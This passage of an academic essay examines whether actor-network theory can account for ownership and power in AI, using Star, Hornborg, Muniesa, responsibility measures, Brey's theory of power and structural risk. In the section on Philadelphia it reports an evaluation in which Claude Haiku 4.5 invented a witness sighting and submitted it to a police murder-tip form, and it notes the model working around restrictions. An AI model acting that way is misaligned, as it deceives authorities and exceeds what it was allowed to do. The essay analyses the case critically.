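But Winner's own example shows why a moral standard isn't enough. He attributed the low bridges to the prejudices of Robert Moses, who built the roads. Joerges concludes in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that the story "turns out to be counterfactual". New York's rules already kept buses off those roads, so the height of the bridges made little difference to who could reach the beach by bus. Raising the bridges without first changing the rules would have achieved nothing. Winner would have helped his cause by tracing what each part contributed, as ANT theorists recommend.

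### A burger without onions

An arrangement can work smoothly for most people and still burden others. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star (1991) argued this in *Power, Technology and the Phenomenology of Conventions*, using her own allergy to onions as an example. McDonald's could serve her a standard burger almost at once, but a burger without onions meant a long wait, so she found it easier to scrape the onions off a standard one. Most customers could treat the restaurant as a black box, ignoring how it worked, but Star had to work around its system on every visit, and nobody recorded that extra work.

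Star concluded that a stable network is stable only for some people, and that others may do unseen work, or suffer, because they don't fit it. She wanted researchers to begin by asking who benefits. Latour and Callon tended to begin with the person building the network, which makes it easy to miss the burdens the network puts on outsiders.

This is a friendly criticism, because Star still wanted to study networks of people and things. Giraud (2024), in *Reassembling the Banal; Pausing Before Inventing Anew*, credits her with bringing inequality and exclusion into ANT, and notes that feminist scholars have continued this work. One of them, María Puig de la Bellacasa, criticised Latour for using caricatures of environmental activists to dismiss the concerns of people whom an arrangement might harm. That criticism may well be fair, but ANT does not require researchers to dismiss such concerns.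 They can start with the customer scraping off the onions just as well as with the head office.

With Star's question, it is easier to identify the people who lose than the people who gain. A customer with a plastic knife would never guess that McDonald's earns much of its income by renting premises to the people who run its restaurants, because finding that out requires reading the leases. The question also doesn't settle which losses matter, since any standard leaves somebody out. Losing a few minutes over a burger is less serious than losing a career, but a researcher needs the kind of criterion that Winner found missing to say so.

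### The labour inside a machine

Star asked ANT researchers to follow different people, but the anthropologist Alf Hornborg rejects ANT's whole way of describing objects. In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017), he argues that researchers can expose exploitative relations between people only if they distinguish people from objects. He wants to distinguish things that can feel from those that can't, and things that use symbols from those that don't.

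Hornborg's central illustration is fetishism, Marx's term for mistaking a relation between people for a property of a thing. Marxists think exposing this mistake can help people free themselves. The writers Hornborg criticises find the term condescending because it implies that the theorist sees through an illusion that has fooled everyone else.

Hornborg worries that people credit machines with what other people's labour made possible. Visitors to a Manchester cotton mill in 1850, for example, admired how much cloth the machines could make. But most of the cotton came from the American South, where enslaved people picked it, and the mill's profits depended on getting it cheaply. Hornborg has long argued that industrial machines depend on unequal exchange of this kind, in which one region receives more labour and more produce of the land than it gives in return, even if the prices look fair.

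A follower of Latour would agree that the machines did not make the cloth alone. Latour says B-52s don't fly and the US Air Force does, and by the same reasoning the mill includes the plantation. A historian could call a spinning machine an actor and still count the hours that people worked in Lancashire and Mississippi. So Hornborg goes too far when he says only his distinctions can expose exploitation.

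He is right on the narrower point that ANT's shared vocabulary for people and things has no word of its own for wronging someone. It can describe a steam engine that gets too little coal and a cotton picker who gets too little food as the same failure to keep an ally supplied. The engine only stops, whereas the picker suffers and somebody has wronged her. A researcher who knows the difference will state it anyway, but in doing so she relies on a distinction between people and things that, under ANT's method, she is not supposed to start with.

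### Patterns that no single case reveals

*What has become of critique* defends an older kind of sociology that looks for lasting social structures. It accepts much of what Latour says, including that calling a company powerful explains little and that sociologists have often written about "society" as if it were a person with plans. But it argues that ANT is wrong to treat every large structure as a figure of speech. Apple, the European Central Bank and the Vatican have no clear physical edges, yet they are real, and each can do things that its members could not do separately.

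It makes a similar case for words such as "patriarchy" and "capitalism". Suppose a sociologist interviews women about their work, observes some workplaces and collects statistics. She finds that women earn less than men and suffer more sexual violence, and that the law of inheritance favours sons. "Patriarchy" is a reasonable name for this pattern, which holds across many places, but she hasn't discovered a hidden thing that causes it.

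This is the most serious objection for the dispute over AI, because the effects of ownership also form a pattern across many cases. Someone who studied one bank as it replaced its clerks with software would see engineers, managers, unions and regulators struggling over the details, and might conclude that the outcome could have gone either way. Someone who compared a hundred banks might find that the shareholders came out ahead in ninety of them, in which case the study of one bank would be accurate but misleading.

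When people talked about structures, Latour usually asked, "In which building? In which bureau?" These questions have good answers for ownership. A share register is stored on a particular computer, and courts and bailiffs enforce what it records. ANT is well suited to explaining how such records keep an owner in control for decades. But a researcher needs tax returns and surveys to learn how many people own shares and whether that number is shrinking. Latour doesn't forbid these sources, and he concedes that giving up the ordinary vocabulary of sociology entirely would be "silly as well as pedantic", but his followers have preferred to study one case at a time.

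ANT's defenders also argue that their opponents assume the domination they ought to explain. Law's 1986 study of the Portuguese empire, for example, explained how a small country controlled trade routes on the other side of the world. Law attributed this control to the things that Lisbon could send to sea and still rely on months later, which he summed up as "documents, devices, and drilled people". His account explains far more than saying that Portugal was powerful, but it is less informative about who in Lisbon took the profits and who in India paid for them.

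Callon's early work on electric cars, retold in Mladenović and Prodanović's *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power* (2026), shows where a focus on owners fails. In 1973 the electricity company EDF published a plan for an electric vehicle and the kind of society that would drive one. Renault was supposed to build the bodywork, but it withdrew and defended its own idea of the car's future. EDF's vehicle ended up as a commercial van with lead-acid batteries. The French state owned both companies at the time, so ownership cannot explain which of them got its way. Renault's factories and engineers, and the fact that petrol cars worked, explain it much better.

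*What has become of critique* also finds a double standard. Callon asked sociologists to stop attacking economists for their unrealistic models and to study what those models do in the world. Latour was less patient with sociologists who write about power, and compared their work to conspiracy theory. If an economist's formula deserves study because it can change a market, ANT's own rule of symmetry seems to require the same treatment for a Marxist's account of capitalism, which has changed many countries.

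### Is ANT a critique of capital?

Fabian Muniesa, who worked with Callon on markets, addresses this question directly in a chapter of Blok, Farías and Roberts's *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory* (2020). He finds that actor-network theory dealt with capital from the start. In the 1970s Latour described laboratory scientists as investors of a sort, who converted credibility into funds and funds into more credibility. In *Science in Action* (1987) he made capitalisation an important part of his explanation of how some places come to dominate others.

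Then, in the 1990s, Callon and Latour became absorbed in markets and mostly stopped writing about capital. They wrote about buyers, sellers and prices, but hardly at all about investment. When Latour presented a draft of a large book on modern institutions in 2007, several people, most vocally the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, asked why capital had no category of its own, but the published version didn't add one.

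The omission matters because merchants and investors value things differently. A merchant asks what something will sell for today. An investor asks what it will earn in future, and counts later earnings for less. If an asset brings in E a year for n years and the investor requires a yearly return of r, its value is:

V = E/(1 + r) + E/(1 + r)² + … + E/(1 + r)ⁿ

Suppose a planned data centre will earn $100 million a year, after running costs, for ten years. An investor who requires a return of 5 per cent a year will value it at about $772 million, while one who requires 15 per cent will value it at about $502 million. If it costs $600 million to build, only the first investor will go ahead, even though the chips, engineers and customers are the same in both cases. Muniesa thinks that calculations like this now do much to determine what gets built, and that ANT should study them as closely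 as it once studied laboratories.

This is the best reply to the charge that ANT ignores capital, because it uses ANT's own methods to explain how investors shape a technology before anyone uses it. Muniesa asks whether ANT can be a critique of capital and answers that it "certainly can be, potentially", though that potential still needs developing. By critique he means examining the tensions in an idea, rather than judging whether something is right or wrong.

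The formula also leaves out who the investor is. A pension fund for nurses and a billionaire who require the same return will build the same data centre, but the income will go to very different people. Muniesa deliberately writes about capital as an operation and less about capitalism, the economic system based on private ownership and profit. So even in his version, someone else has to supply the facts about who owns what.

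### Where the dispute stands

The most recent assessments agree that ANT has neglected inequality but disagree about the remedy. Mladenović, in *Beyond the Network* (2025), reviews about thirty-five years of criticism and suggests that ANT may dilute power rather than omit it, spreading it over so many participants that the idea loses its meaning. He cites the sociologist David Bloor, who thought ANT was better at describing how someone exercises power in a particular case than at explaining why the same groups keep winning.

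He also gives Callon and Law's reply that ANT can study inequality as long as researchers trace how it arises and what keeps it going. This is reasonable, and the story of EDF and Renault shows that such a study need not disperse power. But a reply about what researchers could do doesn't address Bloor's complaint about the work they had already done.

As one remedy, Mladenović considers speaking of assemblages instead of networks, because "network" suggests something loose and reversible, while an assemblage can harden into a lasting hierarchy. Changing the term won't help much by itself, because a researcher who wants to know why a hierarchy has lasted will still have to find out who would lose if it changed and what they can do to prevent that.

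Mladenović ends by asking whether ANT can take lasting structures into account without giving up its defining assumptions. A year later he and Prodanović were more hopeful, and wanted to keep ANT and add ideas from political economy, feminism and the study of colonialism. They point out that laboratories, funding and access to the media often determine whose account of the facts prevails. They also say that ANT can map the ties between banks, regulators and technology companies but doesn't show how to break them.

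ANT can describe a minister and a microphone in the same terms without implying that they are equally influential. Mladenović and Prodanović sometimes write as if ANT held that all participants have equal influence, but they also quote Latour asking researchers to show "what instruments and what chains serve to create asymmetries".

Anders Blok and Casper Bruun Jensen are less willing to concede. They complain that Latour's critics keep attacking caricatures of his work, and they think his late work explains environmental politics better than "grand abstractions like Capitalism". In her reply, Giraud accepts that some critics have caricatured Latour but objects that Blok and Jensen caricature the critics in turn. She says many scholars have spent years reworking Marxist ideas to deal with plantations, extinction and disease, and don't use "capitalism" to explain everything. She also doubts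 that anyone needs to reinvent Latour to address inequality when feminist STS already starts from it.

### Twenty engineers and ChatGPT

Erbay and Joyce (2025) tried out the proposal to combine ANT with an analysis of capitalism in *Opening the Black Box of AI*. They interviewed 20 engineers in the north-eastern United States who were building systems that compose music. Fifteen were academics and five worked in the private sector. Erbay and Joyce used ANT to identify who and what took part in the work. Because they agreed with critics that ANT neglects power, they added capitalism and imperialism as forces acting on all the participants.

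The half of the study that follows ANT worked well. Fifteen of the 20 engineers began a project by asking a generative AI system for code, and all 20 used ChatGPT to find errors. None of them claimed to know how it worked, and none used their own training data. Most relied on the Lakh MIDI dataset, a collection of 176,581 music files. They did not know who had made their data, whether musicians had been involved or whether there were copyright problems. When Erbay and Joyce asked about algorithmic bias, 14 of the engineers described it as a technical matter, and one asked in return whether sociologists knew how to code.

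So these engineers depended on a company they could not inspect and a dataset whose origins they had not looked into. This is a valuable finding about influence, and an analysis that looked only at capitalism would probably have missed part of it. The Lakh dataset dominates this small field, but no company sells it. Colin Raffel assembled it for his doctorate and put it online for anyone to use. It is influential because it is free, convenient and already familiar to everyone else.

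The other half of the study is weaker. Erbay and Joyce observe that the engineers valued efficiency, identify efficiency as a founding value of capitalism, citing Marx, and conclude that capitalist values are present throughout the network. But Soviet planners valued efficiency too, and so do volunteers who want to finish a task sooner. Three quarters of these engineers worked at universities. Some may have felt commercial pressure, since American universities pursue patents and industry money, but wanting to find a bug quickly isn't evidence of that pressure.

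The conclusion about imperialism has a similar problem. People who don't know where their music files came from can't tell an interviewer whose music it was or whether anyone paid for it. To find out, somebody would have to trace the files back to the musicians and read the licences.

The most revealing participant for the dispute about AI is a woman who owned a small music company. She said that nobody writes code from scratch any more, that firms race against time, and that using AI is "a must in this business". She describes herself as having little choice, which somewhat supports Duvenaud, who thinks that competition drives owners as well as workers. It doesn't refute Davidson, whose argument is about the few dozen people at the top of the largest companies and states, not the owners of small firms. Calling both groups capitalists would hide the difference between them. A list of everything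 in the network would hide it too, unless the researcher also asked what would happen to each owner who refused.

Combining the two approaches therefore helped less than it might have. Erbay and Joyce traced the tools carefully but then brought in capitalism as a ready-made explanation, the habit Latour complained about. They could have traced the money just as carefully by asking who paid for ChatGPT, who would own the finished systems and what share the musicians would get.

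### The theory or its users

ANT's neglect of owners comes mostly from how researchers have used the theory, which doesn't exclude owners. They qualify as actors because they make a difference to what others do, and deeds, contracts and share registers are the sort of everyday objects that Latour liked to study. But researchers tend to follow people who give them access, and boards of directors do so much less often than scientists and engineers.

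In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), Timothy Mitchell begins from a different starting point. He takes pipes and coal seams as seriously as Latour would, and he still identifies who gained and who lost from the shift from coal to oil. *What has become of critique* mentions the book among the accomplished work that ANT has influenced. Coal moved from a few mining districts along a few railway lines, so miners, railwaymen and dockers could cut off a country's energy by stopping work together. They used this power to win votes and welfare. Oil needs fewer workers, and companies can send a tanker to another port if workers strike at the first. Mitchell's history resembles Duvenaud's forecast, since in both cases workers lose influence when others need fewer of them.

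But Mitchell's central question, about who could interrupt the supply, came from his interest in democracy, which ANT doesn't require researchers to share. A researcher could follow every rule of ANT, list the oil company next to the pipeline and the harbour, and never ask who got richer. This is easy to do because ANT has no method for comparing how much each participant gained, and its shared vocabulary doesn't include the idea of one person exploiting another. So ANT doesn't make researchers overlook owners, but nothing in its method would alert them if they did.

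## Whether the owner-or-machine question is dissolved or renamed

A follower of Latour who is accused of overlooking owners could reply that "owners or machines?" is a bad question. That reply might dissolve the question or only rename it.

A question dissolves if it assumes something false, so that nothing depends on the answer. Nineteenth-century physicists asked how fast the earth moves through the ether, a substance they thought carried light. After Einstein's 1905 work, they could do physics without an ether, and nobody had to answer the old question in other terms. People have merely renamed a question if they still face every choice it guided, described in new words. For example, a company that starts calling its employees partners still has to decide who can dismiss whom and how much each of them earns.

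The question of whether AI or its owners disempower people guided at least four choices: whether to put checks on particular people or on AI systems, whose income to tax, whether to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, and what to work on first. People who ask it may also assume that either the owner or the machine acts while the other is a tool or a bystander, which contradicts ANT. Even if that assumption is false, some of the choices could still depend on who has power, so each needs checking separately.

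Davidson and Duvenaud want to prevent something, which is why they ask who would gain power, and this test suits that purpose. A defender of ANT might complain that the test suits people who want advice, whereas ANT tries to describe how things happen, and that complaint would be fair from a historian.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

A small incident makes a good test case because Anthropic, the AI company involved, published an account of it. On 18 July 2026, at about 11.30 at night, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a real unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes the model as one that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about the murder and had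 a form for witnesses.

The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the model had seen nobody and that the page gave no description of a killer. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

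ANT's advice is to list who and what took part, and what each changed:

| Participant | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's test designers | Sent the model to live websites and told it to perform tasks there |
| The written instructions | Banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban forms |
| The random selection of pages | Led the model to a murder case |
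| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Posed as a witness, invented a sighting and submitted it |
| The police form | Let the message into the department's records |
| The spam filter | Kept the message from investigators |
| Anthropic's monitoring | Kept a log, but drew nobody's attention to the tip for 72 days |

On the machine reading, Claude filed the tip. Nobody asked it to lie to the police, and a sensible person with the same instructions would have left a murder inquiry alone, so the remedy is a better model. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. The tip fits that description badly because nothing was blocking the model, so teaching it to respect restrictions won't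 help much in cases like this one.

On the owner reading, Anthropic filed the tip, using a tool it had built and deployed. It chose to test on other people's websites, left a gap in its list of banned actions, and would have kept whatever it learned from the results. The remedy on this reading is pressure on the company, such as fines or a deadline for telling the people affected. The police took roughly this view when they said technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) paired the story with news that the White House was requiring AI companies to report security incidents.

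On the distributed reading, the tip came from connecting a model that invents things to a live police form. The model's inventions would have been harmless on a practice page, and so would the form if nothing had filled it in falsely, so the remedy is to break the connection. Anthropic also did this. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to a Korean summary of the company's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic also thinks clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures.

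These remedies can be combined. Anthropic changed the model's training and the connection together, and a regulator could also have fined the company. None of this required deciding first whether Claude or Anthropic was the real author, so to that extent the question dissolves.

But how much of the fault lay in the model does affect whether the fault will recur outside the test. Anthropic's customers use Claude Haiku 4.5 without Anthropic's test around it. If the model tends to invent testimony whenever a form calls for it, disconnecting the company's evaluations protects nobody else. Anthropic seems to accept this. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, it also relies on training and on classifiers, programs that check what a model does, because people give models vague tasks every day. Whether the fault will recur is a better question than "owner or machine?"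 because it has an answer, and researchers could learn more about it by putting other models through the same test and this model through other tests.

The question of who should act also returns. The police could add a check to keep programs off the form, but it might put off a frightened witness. Anthropic could test on copies of websites, but that would cost money and make the tests less realistic. Somebody has to choose between these drawbacks, and the distributed reading doesn't identify who.

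The incident is better evidence about agency than about power. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes the cases it had found as having "minimal real-world impact", and neither the company nor the model gained any lasting influence over the police. The closest the police came to losing power was learning about an entry in their own records 81 days late, and only because Anthropic told them.

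### Sharing out agency in numbers

If an action belongs to several participants, one might try to assign each a share, such as a third to Anthropic and half to Claude. The distributed view could then answer the owner-or-machine question as a matter of degree.

The best-known attempt at such a measure is *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern. It starts from the familiar idea that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This idea works for a vote of 6 to 5, because the result would have changed if any one of the six winning voters had voted the other way. It fails for a vote of 11 to 0, where no single vote made a difference, so the result seems to have no causes.

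Chockler and Halpern's solution is to ask how far the world would have to change before a given participant became decisive. Call the smallest number of other changes k. The participant's degree of responsibility is then:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Something that wasn't a cause under any such change has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides to make it 6–5. Each remaining voter for the winner would then be decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each winning voter has a degree of 1.

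The formula works for machines as well as voters. Suppose three switches are on and any one of them is enough to open a gate. Two would have to be off before the third became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/3. If an accident needed five separate failures, repairing any one of them would have prevented the accident, so each has a degree of 1.

| Case | Other changes needed (k) | Degree for each | Total |
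|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 6 to 5 | 0 | 1, for each of six winning voters | 6 |
| Vote of 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6, for each of eleven voters | 11/6, or about 1.83 |
| Three causes, each enough alone | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Five failures, all needed | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The totals show that these degrees are not shares of a whole. They add up to one for the three switches only by coincidence. One participant can have the highest possible degree without lowering anyone else's, so a company can't reduce its own degree by pointing to other things that were also necessary.

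The tip in Philadelphia resembles the case of five failures. As far as anyone can tell, it would not have been sent without each of the live test, the gap in the instructions, the random selection, the model's invention and the police form. So each gets 1, even the form, which worked as the police intended. The spam filter gets 0 because it acted afterwards. But if we ask why the police heard nothing until October, the filter gets 1, because without it they would presumably have read the tip in July. The figures therefore depend on which outcome we choose, and they rank a form and a company equally.

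If we turned the degrees into shares by dividing each one by the total, the shares would depend on how finely we described the participants. Each of the five participants would get a fifth. But the designers' decision to use live websites and their decision to let the model invent its own tasks were arguably separate, and counting them separately would reduce every share to a sixth, including the police form's, even though only the description of Anthropic had changed.

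The degrees of responsibility also depend on how the modeller describes the case, even when the events are the same. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, Suzy's degree is 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, her degree can rise to 1, because we can consider a world in which Billy throws and misses. If we rule that world out because Billy never misses, her degree falls back to 1/2.

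The measure is also fairly easy to manipulate. When three managers sign an order that needs only one signature, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. A firm that wanted to spread responsibility thinly might collect ten signatures, which would lower each signer's degree to 1/10.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their measure, so they don't offer it as a theory of guilt. Their example is Harry Truman, who was certainly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though whether he did wrong depends on what else he could have done. They define blame separately, as a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations that person thinks possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have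 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Blame in this sense is more useful for Philadelphia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's staff expected one run in a thousand to send somebody a false report, and expected no run to do so if the ban covered forms. Their degree of blame for leaving forms out of the ban is then 0.001 for a false report from any single run, but 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63, for at least one false report from a thousand independent runs. A company that judges its tests one run at a time can therefore seem almost blameless for something it ought to expect. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may look at what someone should have known, which would raise the figure for staff who hadn't considered the risk.

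Some evidence suggests that people share out responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. A version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the responsibility people gave each player more accurately than the simple test of whether the result would have changed. But players in a counting game have much the same job. People's judgements of causes also depend on what they consider normal, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a refined definition that takes this into account. It might rank Anthropic above the form, because police forms normally accept tips and companies don't normally send false ones. That ranking seems right, but it comes from expectations of police and companies that we supply to the formula.

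The measure is best suited to engineering. If a part has a degree of 1, its failure alone would change the outcome, so engineers who want a system to survive failures should look for such parts and add backups. The measure is a good way to find out what an arrangement depends on, but not who runs it.

### Power to act and power over people

Airoldi (2023), in *Computational Authority in Platform Society*, applies to machine learning an old distinction from social theory between "power to", the capacity to act and produce an outcome, and "power over", the domination of other people. Claude had the power to submit a form once Anthropic had connected it to the web. Anthropic had power over the series of tests, since it could end them with one decision and eventually did.

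Sociologists disagree about how far "power to" belongs to a learning system. Airoldi describes a networked view, close to ANT, in which the capacity of Spotify's playlist program can't be separated from the people, data and equipment around it. On the cultural view, learning systems differ from Latour's hotel key because they pick up patterns from data and make decisions that no developer chose. Christian Borch, who holds the cultural view, thinks some trading systems have "true independent agency" and that ANT misses what such systems do to one another. Airoldi considers the two views complementary, but warns that the cultural view can make it harder to say who should answer for the results.

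He then describes four forms that the "power over" of machine learning can take. It can be coercion that people don't see, as when a credit score rules out a loan before anyone reads the application. It can be authority, as when a surgeon decides to operate because a program recommends it. It can reinforce an existing inequality, as when police train a program on biased reports and then send officers where it directs. And it can affect how people see themselves, as when students who know software will check their essays for plagiarism start to monitor their own writing.

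These are real effects, but Airoldi tends to attribute the power to machine learning when by his own account it often seems to belong to somebody else. He says that developers decide a learning system's goal and that the goal reflects their values. In the loan case, a bank wanted fewer bad debts, chose a system to predict them and decided what score was too low. The applicant is certainly under somebody's power, and it seems to be the bank's more than the program's.

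*The Technological Construction of Social Power* (Brey 2007) sets out a theory of power that deals with such cases. It treats "power over" as a special kind of "power to", namely the power to determine what happens to someone or something. One agent exercises power over another's behaviour by deliberately causing the other to act in a way they otherwise would not have. Brey distinguishes five ways of doing this, and a device can take over each. Some of the AI examples below come from Airoldi.

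| Type of power | How A gets B to act | A device that does it for A | A comparable use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Threatens B with a loss | A speed camera | A platform shows influencers' posts to fewer people unless they post in the way it wants |
| Seduction | Offers something B needs and can't easily get elsewhere | A vending machine in a desert that charges $100 for water | An app that is the only source of work in a town pays a bonus for accepting every job |
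| Force | Removes B's other options | A turnstile | A system locks a worker out of an account |
| Manipulation | Hides from B what A is doing or why | A fast-food chair that becomes uncomfortable after a while | A shop sets a different price for each customer without saying so |
| Leadership | Relies on B accepting A's authority or arguments | A traffic light | A surgeon follows a program's advice |

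For Brey, A uses a device as a delegate when A sets it up to change what B does. On this definition the authorities, not the speed camera, have power over drivers, and the camera exercises it for them. Brey could also distinguish the hotel manager from the heavy key, which answers much of Hornborg's objection to treating people and objects alike.

The surgeon's case is harder to fit into this account. Brey says drivers stop at a red light because they accept the authority of the state behind it. A surgeon may follow a program's advice because she thinks computers are accurate, without considering who made it or what they wanted. Airoldi reports that people often treat a conclusion as more legitimate because an algorithm produced it. If so, some authority attaches to the machine and not to anyone behind it, which slightly supports the machine answer. The program's maker may still profit from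 the surgeon's trust but isn't telling her what to do.

A larger problem is that Brey defines the exercise of power as intentional. A system without intentions then can't exercise power, so the definition rules out the machine answer regardless of how machines behave. Brey openly calls this a matter of definition, so it isn't evidence for the owner answer.

Fortunately he doesn't define disempowerment in the same way. He considers people empowered when they can determine the course of their own lives, and they can lose this ability without anyone exercising power over them. One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester in California, which saved more money on large farms than on small ones. A small farm could harvest more cheaply than before and still lose out, because its larger competitors had cut their prices further. New machines can also make a skill less valuable and so weaken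 a worker's bargaining position. Duvenaud makes the same kind of argument about citizens.

In another of Brey's examples, a village replaces its well with running water and comes to depend on the waterworks company. He doesn't count this dependence alone as power, because the company would also need the will and the means to exploit it. The Philadelphia police similarly depended on Anthropic to learn about the tip. Anthropic did tell them, and nothing suggests that it wanted to exploit its position, but the police could do little to make it tell them sooner.

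### Capacity, command and benefit

Brey's theory suggests a middle position, in which many participants may share the capacity to act while a few are in command and receive the benefits. Brey accepts that a technology's effects come from the whole arrangement around it, but he still identifies particular people as holders of power. Rammert's example of a flight to Tenerife fits this pattern, since the airline both chooses the destination and sells the tickets.

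The verdict fits the Philadelphia case well. We can list every participant in an action and still find that very few people were in charge of it. Five participants were needed to produce the tip, but only Anthropic could stop the tests, change the instructions and retrain the model, and it owned the results.

Latour would object that command is distributed too, because it comes from the people who carry out orders, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Altman. That explains well where command comes from, but people can help produce command without having it, just as tenants produce a landlord's income by paying rent but don't own that income. After the five days, Altman could give orders at OpenAI, and most of the 745 people who had signed the letter could not.

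The OpenAI case does show that legal title is a poor test of command. A better test is who could stop the arrangement or change its direction, whose cooperation they would need, and whether they would get it. By that test, sometimes nobody is in command. No one directed the worst fifteen seconds of the flash crash, and no one at OpenAI directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The middle verdict was false in both cases while they lasted, though exchanges and companies later regained control. The verdict is often true, but a theorist can't assume it in advance, just as Brey can't rule out powerful machines by definition.

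Command and benefit can also belong to different people. A nurse whose pension fund owns shares in an AI company gets some of the profit but has almost no say in what the company does. A hired chief executive may run a company and own little of it. Duvenaud's comfortable family, which lives on rents alongside a machine economy, benefits greatly but has no command, whereas Davidson's capital owners have both. The word "owner" covers all of these people, which makes the original question less clear than it looks. Dividing power into capacity, command and benefit does more than rename the question, because it separates cases that "owner" groups together.

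The owner-or-machine question guided four choices, and the one about checks changes the most. Nobody has to choose between restraining people and restraining AI systems, since both may be necessary and it may be easier to change the connection between them. The choice about taxes stays almost the same, as a question about who benefits. The choice about whether to hand decisions to well-aligned AI becomes a question about who could take them back, and the choice of what to work on first depends on which losses of command would be hardest to reverse. So the part of the question about finding a single author for an action dissolves, but the part about who is in charge and who profits remains, and Davidson and Duvenaud can still disagree about it in the new terms.

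Their disagreement is mostly about whether command will last, and Philadelphia is an easy case because Anthropic could cut its evaluations off from the internet with some inconvenience to its researchers. A bank that had dismissed its loan officers and let AI systems make every lending decision would have the same legal right to switch those systems off, but it would have to stop lending until it had hired and trained new staff, and its rivals would take its customers in the meantime.

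## What distributed agency adds to the analysis of structural risk

A bank could become unable in practice to take its lending back from AI systems, even if nobody there was greedy or careless and the systems worked as their makers intended. This kind of danger is usually called structural risk. People who study it already explain outcomes by arrangements, as ANT does, so what they could learn from ANT is less obvious than what it could teach someone who blames the AI or its owners.

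### Risk that one careful person can't remove

The term "structural risk" comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both categories directed attention to the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes the incentives of everyone who makes decisions around it.

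Their historical example is the European railway system in 1914. Because the timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all. On one reading, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

AI could have a similar effect. If better data analysis let one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second state would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if neither used AI in the fighting. Existing incentives can also make AI more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake in the Tempe car because they feared sudden stops would make it look worse than its competitors while a new chief executive was thinking of cutting the project. The crash investigators later found faults in the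 software too, so bad incentives were only part of the cause.

What makes a risk structural, for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, is that it would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 20 skiers cross a slope, and each independently has a one in ten chance of starting an avalanche. The chance of at least one avalanche is:

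1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

With twenty skiers on the steep slope, keeping one at home lowers the chance only to 0.86, while a gentler slope that halves each skier's chance to one in twenty lowers it to 0.64. With only two skiers on the steep slope, the chance is 0.19, and keeping one at home lowers it to 0.10. So how structural a risk is depends partly on how many agents could cause the harm. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so each has more influence over the outcome than one skier among twenty, and it is harder for any of them to claim that its own restraint would change nothing.

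*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 post by Whittlestone and a colleague, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not a separate category. On this view it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, because the Tempe crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. Whittlestone's co-author later had doubts about even this much abstraction, and wrote in the comments that the main point was simply that harm can come from bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in combination.

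The word "structural" also has a drawback that critics of ANT will recognise. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That suggestion is mistaken, though easy to accept. The pressure on Uber's managers helps to explain what they did, but they could have kept a second operator in the car.

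### How compulsory is a race?

Dafoe knew the sociology of technology well, and in 2015 he had published an article on technological determinism in an STS journal. In its strong form, determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. The weaker form holds that society has some influence on technology, but less than technology has on society. Most STS scholars use the word as a criticism, and Dafoe wanted them to take the idea more seriously.

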